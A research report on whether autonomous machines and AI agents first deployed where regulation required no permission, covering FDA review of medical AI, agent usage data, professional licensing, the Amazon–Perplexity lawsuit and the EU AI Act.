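Hospitals' answers suggest that AI's limited usefulness holds back adoption more than the law does. In Poon and colleagues' survey, 77% named immature AI tools as a significant barrier to adoption, 47% named money and 40% regulatory uncertainty. About 90% had deployed AI in radiology at least partly, even though nearly all of that software needs clearance, but few reported great success with it for diagnosis.

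Note-taking software can also be useful even if it makes mistakes, because the doctor was in the room and can spot errors in the draft. A clinic with IDx-DR has nobody who can check the result. The hospital that pays for note-taking software also benefits directly, through less tired doctors and often more complete bills, while Sedasys gave its buyers no comparable direct benefit. A company free to choose between the two kinds of work might well have started with notes even if neither needed clearance.

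England provides a partial comparison. Under national guidance from April 2025, software that uses generative AI to summarise consultations would probably count as a medical device, in the lowest-risk class or higher. For devices in the lowest class, the maker registers the product and declares its own compliance. In June the health service warned that doctors were widely using products that did not meet the rules. Demand was evidently strong enough that a light requirement did not prevent use, at least where enforcement was weak. Requiring a clinical trial of every product might have had a much larger effect.

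The law has more clearly influenced what companies do with language models beyond note-taking. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on sale were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She said many companies were concentrating on administrative tools until the agency explained what it would require. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. Her account is direct testimony that uncertainty about regulation steered companies toward other products, though her work is helping companies with these rules. Elad Walach runs the radiology company Aidoc, which already had 35 entries on the FDA's list. He called guidance on generative AI helpful but not critical.

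Device law is not the only legal limit on medical AI, since state licensing law also affects AI that renews prescriptions.

### What review costs the first company

Economic research gives some support to Levy Friedman's guinea pig comparison. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compared the first high-risk device of each type that needed premarket approval with those that followed. The first entrants spent an average of 7.2 months (34%) longer in review. Stern estimated that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market.

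The extra time had little to do with how novel the technology was. Reviews became shorter after the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device, which suggests that much of the delay came from working out what evidence the agency wanted. Small firms were less likely to be first, as one would expect if a long wait is harder for them to afford. Stern could not randomly choose which companies went first, so pioneers may differ from followers in ways she did not measure. Only 21 AI entries used premarket approval, so her estimate may not apply to the other 1,593. Still, a language model for diagnosis would be a new type of device without FDA guidelines, the case in which her results predict the most delay.

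Rogers's study of deregulated devices, described in the first section, measures a different effect of regulation because it follows established types of device after their review became lighter. An earlier version of the paper also found lower prices for procedures that used those devices. Rogers attributes the lack of a rise in injuries to makers' greater exposure to lawsuits. Under American law, premarket approval shields a company from many lawsuits over injuries, while 510(k) clearance generally does not, so the FDA increased that exposure as well as reducing review when it moved a device from Class III to Class II.

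That limits what his results imply for AI, since nearly all AI devices are already outside the most protected class. His smaller group of moves from Class II to Class I is a closer comparison, but the estimates for it are less certain. The FDA has considered exempting several types of AI radiology device from 510(k). If it exempted them but not similar types, researchers could repeat Rogers's comparison on AI devices.

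### What review prevents

Hundreds of hospitals have used a predictive model that skipped FDA review. Epic, the largest American supplier of medical records software, sold it to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. It was also much worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it than Epic had reported. A trial like the one for IDx-DR would probably have exposed these problems before the model spread, and no lawsuit exposed them afterwards.

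FDA review often demands much less than that trial. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reported that, of 1,357 authorised AI devices, only 34 were linked to registered trials that followed patients forward in time, and researchers had tested only three on outcomes such as death or readmission. Some AI devices cleared through 510(k) have predicates that trace back to products with no AI. Clearance therefore gives a buyer less assurance than the word suggests. Critics could use this weakness to argue either for abolishing the review or for making it stricter.

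In its August paper, the FDA also raised the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale and monitoring products more closely afterwards. That would give companies permission sooner and let them learn from real use, as the rail regulator did with Rio Tinto's trains. But the FDA's current reporting system would be a poor basis for that monitoring. Alshahrani cites an analysis of 943 adverse event reports linked to 823 AI devices, in which many problems reflected user error and important details were often missing. The FDA often could not tell from such reports whether the AI had caused the harm.

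## AI agents so far: software work and licensed work

Nobody needs a licence to write software, but every American state requires one to prescribe drugs or to represent someone else in court. Most of the work AI agents do is in software, which is what we would expect if licensing decided where they work. But software also suits agents for reasons unrelated to law, so this pattern alone doesn't show that licensing held agents back in other fields.

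### Where agents are at work

The AI company Anthropic can see each tool call its customers' agents make, such as running a program or sending an email. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 of these calls from late 2025 and early 2026. Software engineering accounted for 49.7% of them, sales for 4.3%, finance for 4.0% and law for 0.9%, according to SaaStr's *AI Agents in Sales and Finance Aren't Behind, They're Just Next*, which takes the figures from Anthropic's chart. Medicine accounted for a few percent at most.

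In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute looked beyond any one company, collecting 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents to use. Software tools made up 67% of them and 90% of downloads. Downloads overstate the share somewhat, because they mostly record developers installing tools to try them out. On Smithery, a registry that also counts uses of tools running on remote servers, software tools had an 80% share.

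OpenAI's business customers show a similar concentration. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, which draws on a sample of more than 10 million messages, reports that coding and running computer systems or other agents made up nearly 75% of messages to agents. These categories describe the task rather than the worker's profession, so a lawyer's request for a script to sort contracts would presumably count as coding. In design departments, coding accounted for almost 60% of messages to agents.

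Pan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and got very different results. Stein reports the fields in which 69 of them had deployed agents, and finance and banking came close behind technology.

| What the study counted | Software or technology | Licensed fields |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by Anthropic's customers | 49.7% | Finance 4.0%, law 0.9%, medicine a few percent at most |
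| Downloads of public agent tools (Stein) | 90% | – |
| Messages to agents from OpenAI's business customers | Nearly 75% | – |
| Queries to Perplexity's browser agent, July to October 2025 | 30.4% | – |
| Deployments in the practitioner survey, several answers allowed | 48% | Finance and banking 44%, legal compliance 17% |

Finance accounts for 4% of activity in one row and 44% of deployments in another, largely because the two rows use different units. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 tool calls to fix a bug and a finance agent makes 10 to match an invoice to a payment. If each did the same number of jobs, coding would still account for 95% of the calls. Anthropic acknowledges that its method over-represents work that takes many calls. The survey has the opposite weakness, because it gives a bank with one small trial the same weight as a bank that runs agents all day. It also has only 69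 responses.

The software share also depends on the product. Perplexity sells its browser agent to ordinary consumers, who use it to study, shop and plan trips, and the agent has the lowest software share in the table.

No single company can measure the whole market. Anthropic cannot observe agents built on other companies' models, including any that hospitals and banks run on their own computers. It often cannot tell whether a transaction is real or a test, or whether an employee checks the agent's work afterwards. Most importantly, usage data omit agents that nobody built because of legal barriers. A low figure for medicine could reflect legal limits, technical limits or a lack of interest, and the data cannot show which.

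### The licence or the code?

Software work suits agents for at least three reasons besides needing no licence. Developers have published enormous amounts of code, which AI companies use for training. An agent can run a program to see whether it works, whereas checking a contract or a diagnosis may take as much expertise as producing it. And a developer can restore the previous version of a file in seconds. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) points out that whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself, not on whether a human approved it. A payment or a court filing is hard to reverse whoever authorised it. Only 0.8% of the tool calls that Anthropic studied appeared irreversible.

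OpenAI gives similar reasons why software came first, and adds that progress in coding speeds up AI research. AI companies therefore had their own reason to make agents good at code before anything else.

Sales helps to separate the explanations because it needs no licence and lacks these advantages. If licensing were the main limit, agents should be used far more in sales than in finance, but the two fields' shares in Anthropic's data are almost identical. Employment figures also suggest that law's share of the tool calls is roughly in line with its size, while software's is unusually large. Legal occupations make up a little under 1% of American jobs, about the same as law's share of the calls. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 4%, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026), but software accounts for half the calls.

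Shopkeeping needs no professional licence either. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 trial in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first version lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to anyone who asked. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Newer models are more capable, but in 2025 the technology was clearly the limit on this job.

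The best comparison comes from inside OpenAI. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of each employee's AI output came from the agent Codex rather than the chatbot ChatGPT. In January 2026, engineers already got more than half of theirs from Codex, while the legal and recruiting departments got almost none. In those two departments, the share reached about 20% by early April and 75% within another month. The rules on practising law did not change in those months, but the tools improved and OpenAI ran training sessions. Recruiting, which needs no licence, started just as late as legal.

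OpenAI is an unusual employer because its staff know the product and can use as much of it as they like. Among its business customers, the average legal user still got only 1.9% of their AI output from Codex in June, compared with 26.8% for the average engineer. Codex's share of legal users' combined AI output was much higher, at 17.6%, because a few people used it heavily. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the number of legal users grew 108-fold between February and June, compared with fivefold for engineers, but does not give the starting number.

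These figures fit the checking explanation better than the licensing one, at least while a professional stays in charge. A lawyer who gives research to an agent and signs the result needs no new permission. The figures are much weaker evidence about agents that would replace the lawyer, which is where licensing law applies.

### Human steering in software

Software work also shows how far agents get when no licensing rule requires a human. Google said in spring 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, which its developers then reviewed, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. In October, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. By the definition used here, at most 12% of those changes were autonomous.

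Google's engineers have the training data, the tests and the ability to undo mistakes, and the company has a strong reason to save their time. Something other than licensing keeps them involved. The agents may make too many errors, or they may do the work well but need someone to decide what is worth building. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. The 88% probably includes many changes in which the human mainly chose the goal.

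Habit and trust also affect how much agents do on their own. New users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They still supervise it, but by watching for trouble rather than approving every action. In Anthropic's autonomy study, 73% of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement, which the company considers an upper bound.

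But people are giving agents larger jobs. Johnston and colleagues estimated that 2.1% of individual Codex users sent at least one request in December 2025 that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026 the share was 25.6%.

### What the rules for licensed work require

Some professional rules ban AI agents outright, some require a named human, and others only determine who is responsible for any harm.

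| Work and place | Effect of the rule on an agent |
|---|---|
| Prescription renewals, most American states | A licensed prescriber must authorise each one |
| Prescription renewals, Utah's programme | One company's agent may renew alone after a trial period |
| Therapy, Illinois | Banned, though therapists may use AI for support tasks |
| Legal advice and representation, most American states | A licensed lawyer must take responsibility |
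| Small debt claims, England | Allowed within an authorised firm with named solicitors |
| Consumer lending, United States | No ban and no required human, but the lender must give accurate reasons for a refusal |
| Retail finance, United Kingdom | Named managers answer for the firm's conduct |

### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The system belongs to Doctronic, a New York start-up. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy waived the usual licensing rule for the company under a regulatory sandbox that the legislature created in 2024.

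A patient in Utah who already has a prescription answers questions about symptoms, side effects and other medicines. The system checks the prescription history and either sends a renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. At launch, each renewal cost $4 and the system covered about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions. The state excluded painkillers with a risk of abuse, drugs for attention disorders, and injections. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could handle that class alone. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance for the system, as a doctor would.

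The review period resembles the stages that Australia's rail regulator set for Rio Tinto, but 250 cases is a small sample. Even if doctors found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 120 in 10,000 renewals, by the calculation used earlier for Monarch's tractors. The review would probably miss a system that was dangerous to a small number of patients, though it would catch one that was often wrong.

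The results Doctronic offered before the launch came from a different task, urgent care, where its system's treatment plan matched the doctors' plan in all but four of 500 cases (99.2%). The match rate doesn't show who was right, and renewals raise other questions, such as whether a patient who feels well should have had a blood test. The programme's most useful results would be how often the reviewing doctors overturned a renewal and how many patients were harmed afterwards.

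The law clearly limited this job, because Doctronic asked for permission and started when Utah gave it. The job was also modest, since a doctor had already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and a wrong renewal is usually easier to correct than a wrong first prescription. Doctronic went to the state that offered a waiver and agreed to a narrow list of drugs. That fits displacement, but a careful company might have begun with renewals anyway.

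### Therapy and legal advice

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, enacted in August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The therapist may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000 each. Nevada passed a law that summer prohibiting companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care.

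The Illinois law, like California's rule on driverless tractors, includes no review that a company could pass. An AI voice agent like Limbic's, which the FDA accepted into its sandbox, would probably break the law if it treated people in Illinois by itself.

The evidence on whether such a system is ready is mixed. In a trial by Heinz and colleagues (2025) at Dartmouth, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders either used a therapy chatbot for four weeks or waited. Symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% among users with that condition. But researchers monitored the conversations and stepped in when a message was unsafe, so the trial did not test autonomous operation. Supporters of the ban warn that a chatbot could mishandle someone who is suicidal. Opponents reply that many people cannot find or afford a therapist and will turn to general chatbots instead.

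American states also forbid non-lawyers to practise law, and most define practice broadly enough to cover advice on a particular person's case. In January 2023 the start-up DoNotPay planned to have its AI coach a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. Its founder, Joshua Browder, cancelled the plan after what he said were threats of prosecution from state bar officials. The product may not have been ready either. The Federal Trade Commission later accused DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's, and the company paid $193,000 to settle.

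A lawyer who uses an agent faces a much lighter rule. No court or bar association has to approve the software, but the lawyer remains responsible for the work. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. Lawyers therefore have to check what an agent writes, which reduces the time it saves them.

England has taken a middle course. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover debts of up to £10,000. The client approves each step, the system may not suggest case law, and named solicitors are accountable for its work. Such a firm would be harder to set up in most American states, partly because they don't let non-lawyers invest in law firms. Arizona dropped that restriction in 2021, and Utah has allowed experiments in a sandbox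 for legal services since 2020.

### Supervision in finance

Financial rules mostly let firms choose their technology and hold them responsible for the result. In April 2026, American bank regulators revised their guidance on the risks of statistical and AI models. They excluded agents, which they called "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to manage them under their general risk controls. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) treats the exclusion as a gap in supervision. The exclusion also gives banks that want to deploy agents one less set of specific requirements to satisfy.

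A lender that refuses credit must still tell the applicant the main reasons, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors it considered. The rule doesn't mention agents or require a human to decide. But it is hard to meet when one agent finds the documents, a second interprets them and a third combines the results. Guda and colleagues worked on such a system, which checked the identity of people applying for a consumer credit product. It settled about four in five cases on the same day, while staff had needed several days.

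Internal auditors then found that the system had kept using an outdated policy, so it required extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. They also found that nobody could match its records of its actions to individual cases. Neither problem stopped the deployment. This work is regulated, but the rules for checking an answer are fairly clear, and an agent did most of it. This again suggests that the ability to check answers matters at least as much as regulation.

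In stockbroking, responsibility is more personal. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, requires each firm to appoint qualified supervisors for its business. Britain's senior managers regime makes named individuals accountable for their part of a financial firm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that this regime works poorly when nobody can foresee what an agent will do, because the managers answer for something they neither understand nor control. A 2026 review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority recognised the same problem.

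A rule like this allows autonomous operation, since an accountable manager does not have to watch each action. But it may discourage autonomous operation, because a manager whose career depends on the agent's conduct will probably insist on human checks that the law does not require.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

An agent needs no licence to buy groceries for its user, but it does need the shop to allow it access. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent that can log in to the user's Amazon account, compare products and place an order. Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in San Francisco in November 2025, accusing it of ignoring repeated requests to keep the agent out and of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

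Perplexity replied that an agent working on a customer's instructions should have the same access as the customer. It also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising revenue from agents, which don't respond to sponsored products. Amazon answered that outside agents put customers' accounts at risk, and that services which buy on someone's behalf should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision to refuse them. The security risk may be real, but Amazon also gains from excluding a competitor because it sells its own AI shopping assistant.

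The dispute mainly concerns the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law. It prohibits access to a computer "without authorization" but does not specify whether the account holder or the website grants it. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that users' consent was not enough for a company to keep logging in to Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop.

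On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary order requiring Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon customers' accounts until the case was decided. She found that Amazon would probably win, because Perplexity had the users' permission but not Amazon's. Later that month the appeals court put her order on hold.

If Amazon's reading prevails, federal law will back a website's refusal to admit an agent, and the website's permission will work much like a permit that a competitor can deny. When Paccar wanted an observer in Aurora's trucks, Aurora could buy trucks from another maker. Perplexity can send its agent to other shops, but the agent can't use a customer's Amazon account there. Large websites could then decide which agents can act for consumers, and might charge for access or admit only their own.

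### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the broadest law that might apply to agents. Lawmakers drafted it before agents were in wide use. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the act, but that many are not "high-risk", the category with the heaviest duties. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its maker intends it for one of eight sensitive areas, which include education, employment, the administration of justice, and essential services such as credit.

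For a high-risk system, the maker has to manage risks, keep technical documents and build in automatic logs. People must be able to oversee the system and stop it, and a more autonomous system needs stronger oversight. In most of the eight areas the maker assesses its own compliance, so the act is closer to certification by the manufacturer than to prior permission from an authority. The oversight requirement may still rule out an agent that acts too fast for anyone to follow.

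These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They therefore cannot have directly stopped any agent so far. Some companies may have held back in anticipation, but if agents remain rare in European hiring or lending before the end of 2027, the more likely cause is another law, such as the EU's data protection rules, or limits in the technology or demand.

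It is unclear how the duties will apply to a general-purpose agent. Suppose a company sells an agent as an office assistant, and a customer's personnel manager asks it to rank job applicants. The seller never intended it for recruitment, which is one of the sensitive areas. Under the act, a business that uses a system for a new high-risk purpose can take on the maker's duties. The employer would then have to document and test a system that only the seller and the developer of the underlying model understand.

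The seller could forbid such uses in its terms, but an agent may reach a sensitive task partway through a longer job without anyone having planned it. Gardhouse and colleagues trace the difficulty to an assumption that a system has clear boundaries and a fairly stable level of risk once it is on sale. That assumption may not hold for an agent that can pick up new tools and plan its own steps.

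## Did deployment move first to where no permission was needed?

In most of the cases, autonomous operation began in a place or task with lighter rules than the one companies most wanted. In fewer cases the law was the reason it began there, and in fewer still an earlier permit would have made the main use start sooner. The verdicts below concern when the main use began, not how fast it spread. "Both in turn" means the technology was the limit at first and the law was later.

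| Case | Permission required | Early autonomous operation | Displacement | Permission gap | Strongest rival explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery drones, United States | Air carrier certificate and exemptions | Rwanda, 2016 | Another country | One to seven years (Zipline) | Drones could not detect aircraft that don't broadcast | Both in turn |
| Mine haul trucks | Approved plan in Western Australia until 2022, then notification | Chile and Western Australia, 2008 | None | None found | Cost of converting a mine | Capability bound |
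| Rio Tinto's trains | Rail accreditation | The same railway, 2018 | None | Seven months or less | Software and mechanical delays | Mostly capability bound |
| Tractors beside farmworkers, California | Unlawful without a variance | Other states, empty fields | Other states, supervised trials | Unknown | Orchard machines still in trials | Unclear |
| Robotaxis | Several permits in California, very little in Arizona and Texas | Phoenix, 2020 | Another state (Uber) | 8 to 16 months in San Francisco, none in Phoenix or Austin | Cars not ready, more riders elsewhere | Capability bound in Arizona and Texas, both in turn in California |
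| Highway freight trucks | Unlawful in California until April 2026, very little in Texas | Private oilfield roads, 2024 | Another state | 5 to 19 months so far in California | Texas has better routes | Capability bound in Texas, both in turn in California |
| AI eye screening | FDA review | American clinics, 2018 | None | About three months | Accuracy took a trial to show | Capability bound |
| Diagnosis by language model | FDA review | None authorised | Lesser task | Unknown | Unreliable answers | Unclear |
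| Prescription renewals | Licensed prescriber, or Utah's waiver | Utah, 2026 | Another state, lesser task | Unknown | A careful company might start there anyway | Permission bound |
| Coding agents | None | Software companies | None | None | Code is easy to check and undo | Capability bound |

Prescription renewals are the only case with an unqualified verdict of "permission bound", and the evidence for it is weak. The verdict assumes that Doctronic's system was ready, which the company's published results do not establish.

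### Three claims that people run together

People who cite these cases often make three claims at once, though each can be true without the next: that early deployment happened in less regulated settings, that companies were there because of the law, and that lifting the rule elsewhere would have made the main use happen sooner.

The easiest claim to support is that the early settings were less regulated. Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix, Kodiak's trucks started on private roads, and agents do most of their work in software. But Western Australia expected mines to get a plan approved, and IDx-DR went through FDA review. Rwanda had permission rules too. In January 2018, more than a year after Zipline started, it adopted a framework that let companies test new drones only if they could prove that they met certain safety standards, according to the World Economic Forum's *Revamping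 drone regulations for innovation and safety*.

There is good evidence that companies chose a location because of its laws in four cases: Uber in Arizona, Amazon's tests abroad, Doctronic in Utah and freight trucks in Texas. Jalopnik's *Autonomous Truck Companies Are Leaving California For Texas* reports that Kodiak, Aurora and Gatik moved their testing to Texas after the state's 2017 law.

Waymo's history is more mixed. Insurance Journal's *Arizona Became Autonomous Hotbed Prior to Uber's Deadly Crash* (2018) suggested that California's reporting duties might be driving tests elsewhere, and noted that Waymo had nearly halved its autonomous testing in the state. But Waymo was also preparing its Phoenix service at the time, and it later put most of its fleet in California.

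Uber's move to Arizona shows that a rule can push a company elsewhere without delaying the technology's main use. Uber's cars still needed a safety driver in Arizona, even though the law there was lighter. If California had dropped its permit in 2016, San Francisco would have got more supervised tests but no driverless taxi service. Britain let Amazon test delivery drones, but no regular service followed. By contrast, the law delayed paid rides in Waymo's Ojai vans without pushing the vans elsewhere.

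The claim that lifting a rule would have brought the main use forward holds in the fewest cases: robotaxi fares in San Francisco, Zoox's fares in Las Vegas, American drone delivery since about 2022, and probably heavy trucks in California since 2025 or 2026. In each case, a company had a working service somewhere before the law let it start. The gaps that can be estimated with any confidence range from a few weeks to about a year and a half. Zipline's seven-year gap is only an upper bound.

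### Applying the four tests

Comparing places gives contradictory answers. Driverless freight trucks are in Texas and not in California, as we would expect if the law were the limit, but most robotaxis are in California. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a table of state laws from about June 2023 that lists 23 states allowing deployment of automated vehicles. Driverless taxis were carrying the public in three of them. Kansas, Mississippi and West Virginia all allowed deployment, but no robotaxi company had come. By April 2026 the number of states allowing full deployment had risen only to 26, according to MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* (2026).

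In late 2024, Buckley and colleagues also asked five companies that might operate in Washington, DC, including Uber, Volkswagen and Nuro, how they choose markets. The companies said they look for existing demand for ride-hailing and delivery, good roads and signals, and suitable weather. They called stable regulation crucial, whether it is strict as in California or light as in Texas, because a new rule could ruin an expensive investment in a city. They also said heavy reporting duties make a place less attractive. Companies have an interest in saying these things to a city that is writing its rules, but their emphasis on stability fits Waymo's willingness to get permits in California. A state can therefore lose companies by leaving its law uncertain, even if it requires no permit today.

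Comparing one company under two regulators mostly suggests that the law did not set the pace. Waymo opened in San Francisco before Austin, although Austin required no permit. Tesla kept safety monitors in its Texas cars for more than a year when no Texas rule required them.

Rule changes had quick effects when a company already had a finished product. Zoox began charging within weeks of its exemption, and Waymo opened the Ojai to all riders within days of approval. When Texas legalised driverless cars in 2017, no company had a car ready, and nothing comparable followed for years. Western Australia's change in 2022 also had little visible effect, because its mines could already get approval. The FAA's general drone rule will be a useful test. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) argues that the rule could make routine long-range flights possible, but that much depends on getting the rule's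 safety design right.

The most informative test is whether companies use the permission they have. Aurora and Kodiak left much of their freedom in Texas unused, while the large drone companies used each approval and asked for another. None of the tests can settle the question of California's tractors without a count from comparable orchards elsewhere.

### Statistical evidence from medical devices

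The best statistics come from medicine, where companies often take the same product to two regulators and each approval has a date. *Approval of artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices in the USA* (Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger, 2021) counted 222 AI devices approved in the United States and 240 in Europe between 2015 and early 2020. Of the 124 approved in both, 80 were approved first in Europe. European certification preceded American 510(k) clearance by a median of 166 days, after adjustment for the maker's country and size, the medical specialty and the intended user. Europe's rules were lighter then, and makers certified their own products in the lowest-risk class, which made up 35% of the European total.

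A lead of five and a half months is modest, and some of it may reflect the order in which companies chose to apply. Of the 338 different devices on the two lists, 44 were approved first in America, where the regulator is more demanding, and 98 were approved only there. Together they make up 42% of the total. Europe's public records are incomplete, so this share is probably too high, but lighter rules clearly did not attract every company. The study measured approvals rather than use, and most of these devices help a clinician instead of working autonomously.

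The pattern is stronger for higher-risk products. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) examined 27 devices that the FDA approved under priority review from 2006 to 2013. Twenty were new to the American market, and 15 of those were already available abroad. But the main clinical trial took a median of three years, compared with 15 months for the FDA's review. The law also accounts for part of the trial time, since a company might have run a shorter trial or none if the law had allowed it.

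Sedasys, the sedation machine that hospitals hardly bought, was one of the 15. Its trial lasted under eight months, and its review took just over five years, including the rejection, the appeal and any time the FDA spent waiting for the company. The law was clearly the limit on American sales until 2013, and weak demand was the main limit after that.

PlasticsToday's *Gone Are the Days of Europe-First Medical Device Innovation* describes a study by researchers at Harvard and King's College London of 309 heart, bone and nerve devices approved in both Europe and the United States. Sixty-three per cent reached Europe first, and those were three times as likely as the rest to need safety alerts and recalls. This could reflect weaker review in Europe, or a tendency to launch riskier designs where review was lighter.

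Europe then tightened its rules, which allows the reverse comparison. Medical Device Network reported that in a 2024 survey of 138 device makers by the trade association MedTech Europe, the choice of the EU for a first launch had fallen by 33% among large firms and 19% among small and medium-sized ones. The association campaigns for lighter rules, and a firm can say it prefers America without changing its plans. The larger fall among big firms is surprising, since compliance costs are a greater burden for small ones. Perhaps big firms find it easier to start in another market.

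*The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026) reviews this evidence and concludes that manufacturers increasingly launch outside the EU. It reports that EU certification takes a median of 19 to 22 months, but its evidence linking certification time to innovation comes from one voluntary survey and one economic model. The model estimates the effect of giving makers of the highest-risk devices three more years of patent-style protection to offset the time lost. Development effort aimed at Europe would rise by 5.6% when the model includes the American market, and by 13.5% when it doesn't.

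The review also found that digital health and wearables, which are mostly in the more lightly regulated classes, are growing faster than high-risk implants. This supports the claim that deployment moved first to less regulated settings, but not the claim that regulation was the cause, because software is also cheaper to make and distribute than implants.

Rogers has the strongest design for measuring the effect of lifting a rule, because the device types he compared had followed similar trends beforehand. In the 2023 version of his paper, after a device type left the strictest class, entry rose tenfold among firms with no previously approved device and fourfold among firms already selling other types. If something similar is true of autonomous machines, permission gaps understate the effect of a rule, because they include delays to existing companies but not the companies that never started.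 But the FDA had years of safety data on the devices it deregulated, and regulators have no such record for most autonomous machines.

Comparable estimates for vehicles and drones are scarce. *Future of AI is in the states* proposes using differences between state vehicle laws to measure the effects of AI policy, but it reports no results. Portuese (2024), in *Navigating the Skies of Regulation and Innovation*, compares drone rules and markets in the EU and the United States. A comparison of only two jurisdictions can't separate the effect of the rules from the effects of everything else that differs between them.

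A study of American states would have to account for reverse causation. Arizona's governor courted Uber in 2016 with the line "California may not want you, but we do". If a state changes its law because a company is already on its way, a simple comparison would make it look as if the law had attracted the company. The sample is also small, since one company runs most of the driverless taxis and has opened in perhaps 20 cities.

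### The failures nobody remembers

The ten cases in the table are not a random sample. Most are well known because somebody fought over the law, which makes the law look like a more common limit than it is. When a machine fails where no permission is needed, no hearing, petition or founder's complaint draws attention to it. In 2020, for example, Walmart dropped the shelf-scanning robots it had put in about 500 stores, reportedly because its staff could do the work about as well. No authority had to approve those robots, and few people writing about regulation mention them.

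Suppose companies build 100 kinds of autonomous machine. The law delays five, and 60 others fail because they work badly or cost too much. The law therefore accounts for five of the 65 setbacks, or one in 13. If the press covers all five delays but only ten of the failures, a reader will think the law accounts for a third.

Records of approved products have a similar gap. Rising and Moscovitch could get detailed data only on devices that the FDA approved, not on the 11 others that it rejected or their makers withdrew. A device sold in Europe but not in America might seem to be held up by slow review when it had actually failed to show that it worked.

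The known cases can also understate the law's effect. If a founder reads the Illinois therapy law and decides to build a scheduling tool instead, there is no application or prototype to show what the law prevented. The known cases probably exaggerate the law's role among machines that companies built, and they provide almost no evidence about machines that companies never tried to build.

### Observers, faster approvals and withdrawn permits

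In many of these cases a person stays with the machine, but a rule requires it in only some of them. The FAA required observers for drones, but Paccar asked for one in Aurora's trucks without any public authority requiring it. A company's behavior once no rule applies is better evidence of whether the law was the reason than the person's presence. Zipline flew without observers after it got permission, whereas Tesla kept its monitors even though no rule required them.

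Approvals often speed up with experience, as they did for the FAA's drone carrier certificates. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern's study of medical devices, suggests that the reason may have more to do with paperwork than with the machines. A gap measured on the first applicant will therefore overstate the wait for later ones, unless they ask for something larger, as Waymo did in its fourth request to the CPUC.

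States can also withdraw permission after an accident, as Arizona did with Uber and California did with Cruise. Both states let rival companies continue. The model in the first section treats permission as a single date, but for these companies it depended on the regulator's continued confidence in the machine. The suspensions were legal acts, but they also reflected new evidence about capability, so the law alone did not stop these companies.

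### Did the early sites build a safety record?

Early operation helped most when the later use closely resembled it. Rio Tinto collected its evidence on the railway where it wanted to run driverless trains. Waymo ran driverless cars in Phoenix for about 17 months before it carried employees in driverless cars in San Francisco, using much the same system. Zipline could learn much less about avoiding other aircraft from its years in Rwanda, and experience with mine trucks contributed little to city driving.

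Somebody also has to record the experience in a form that other regulators can use. California's tractor committee found almost no usable data from states that allow driverless tractors. Europe had a similar problem with its early medical devices, because the private bodies that certified them often did not publish the data they had reviewed.

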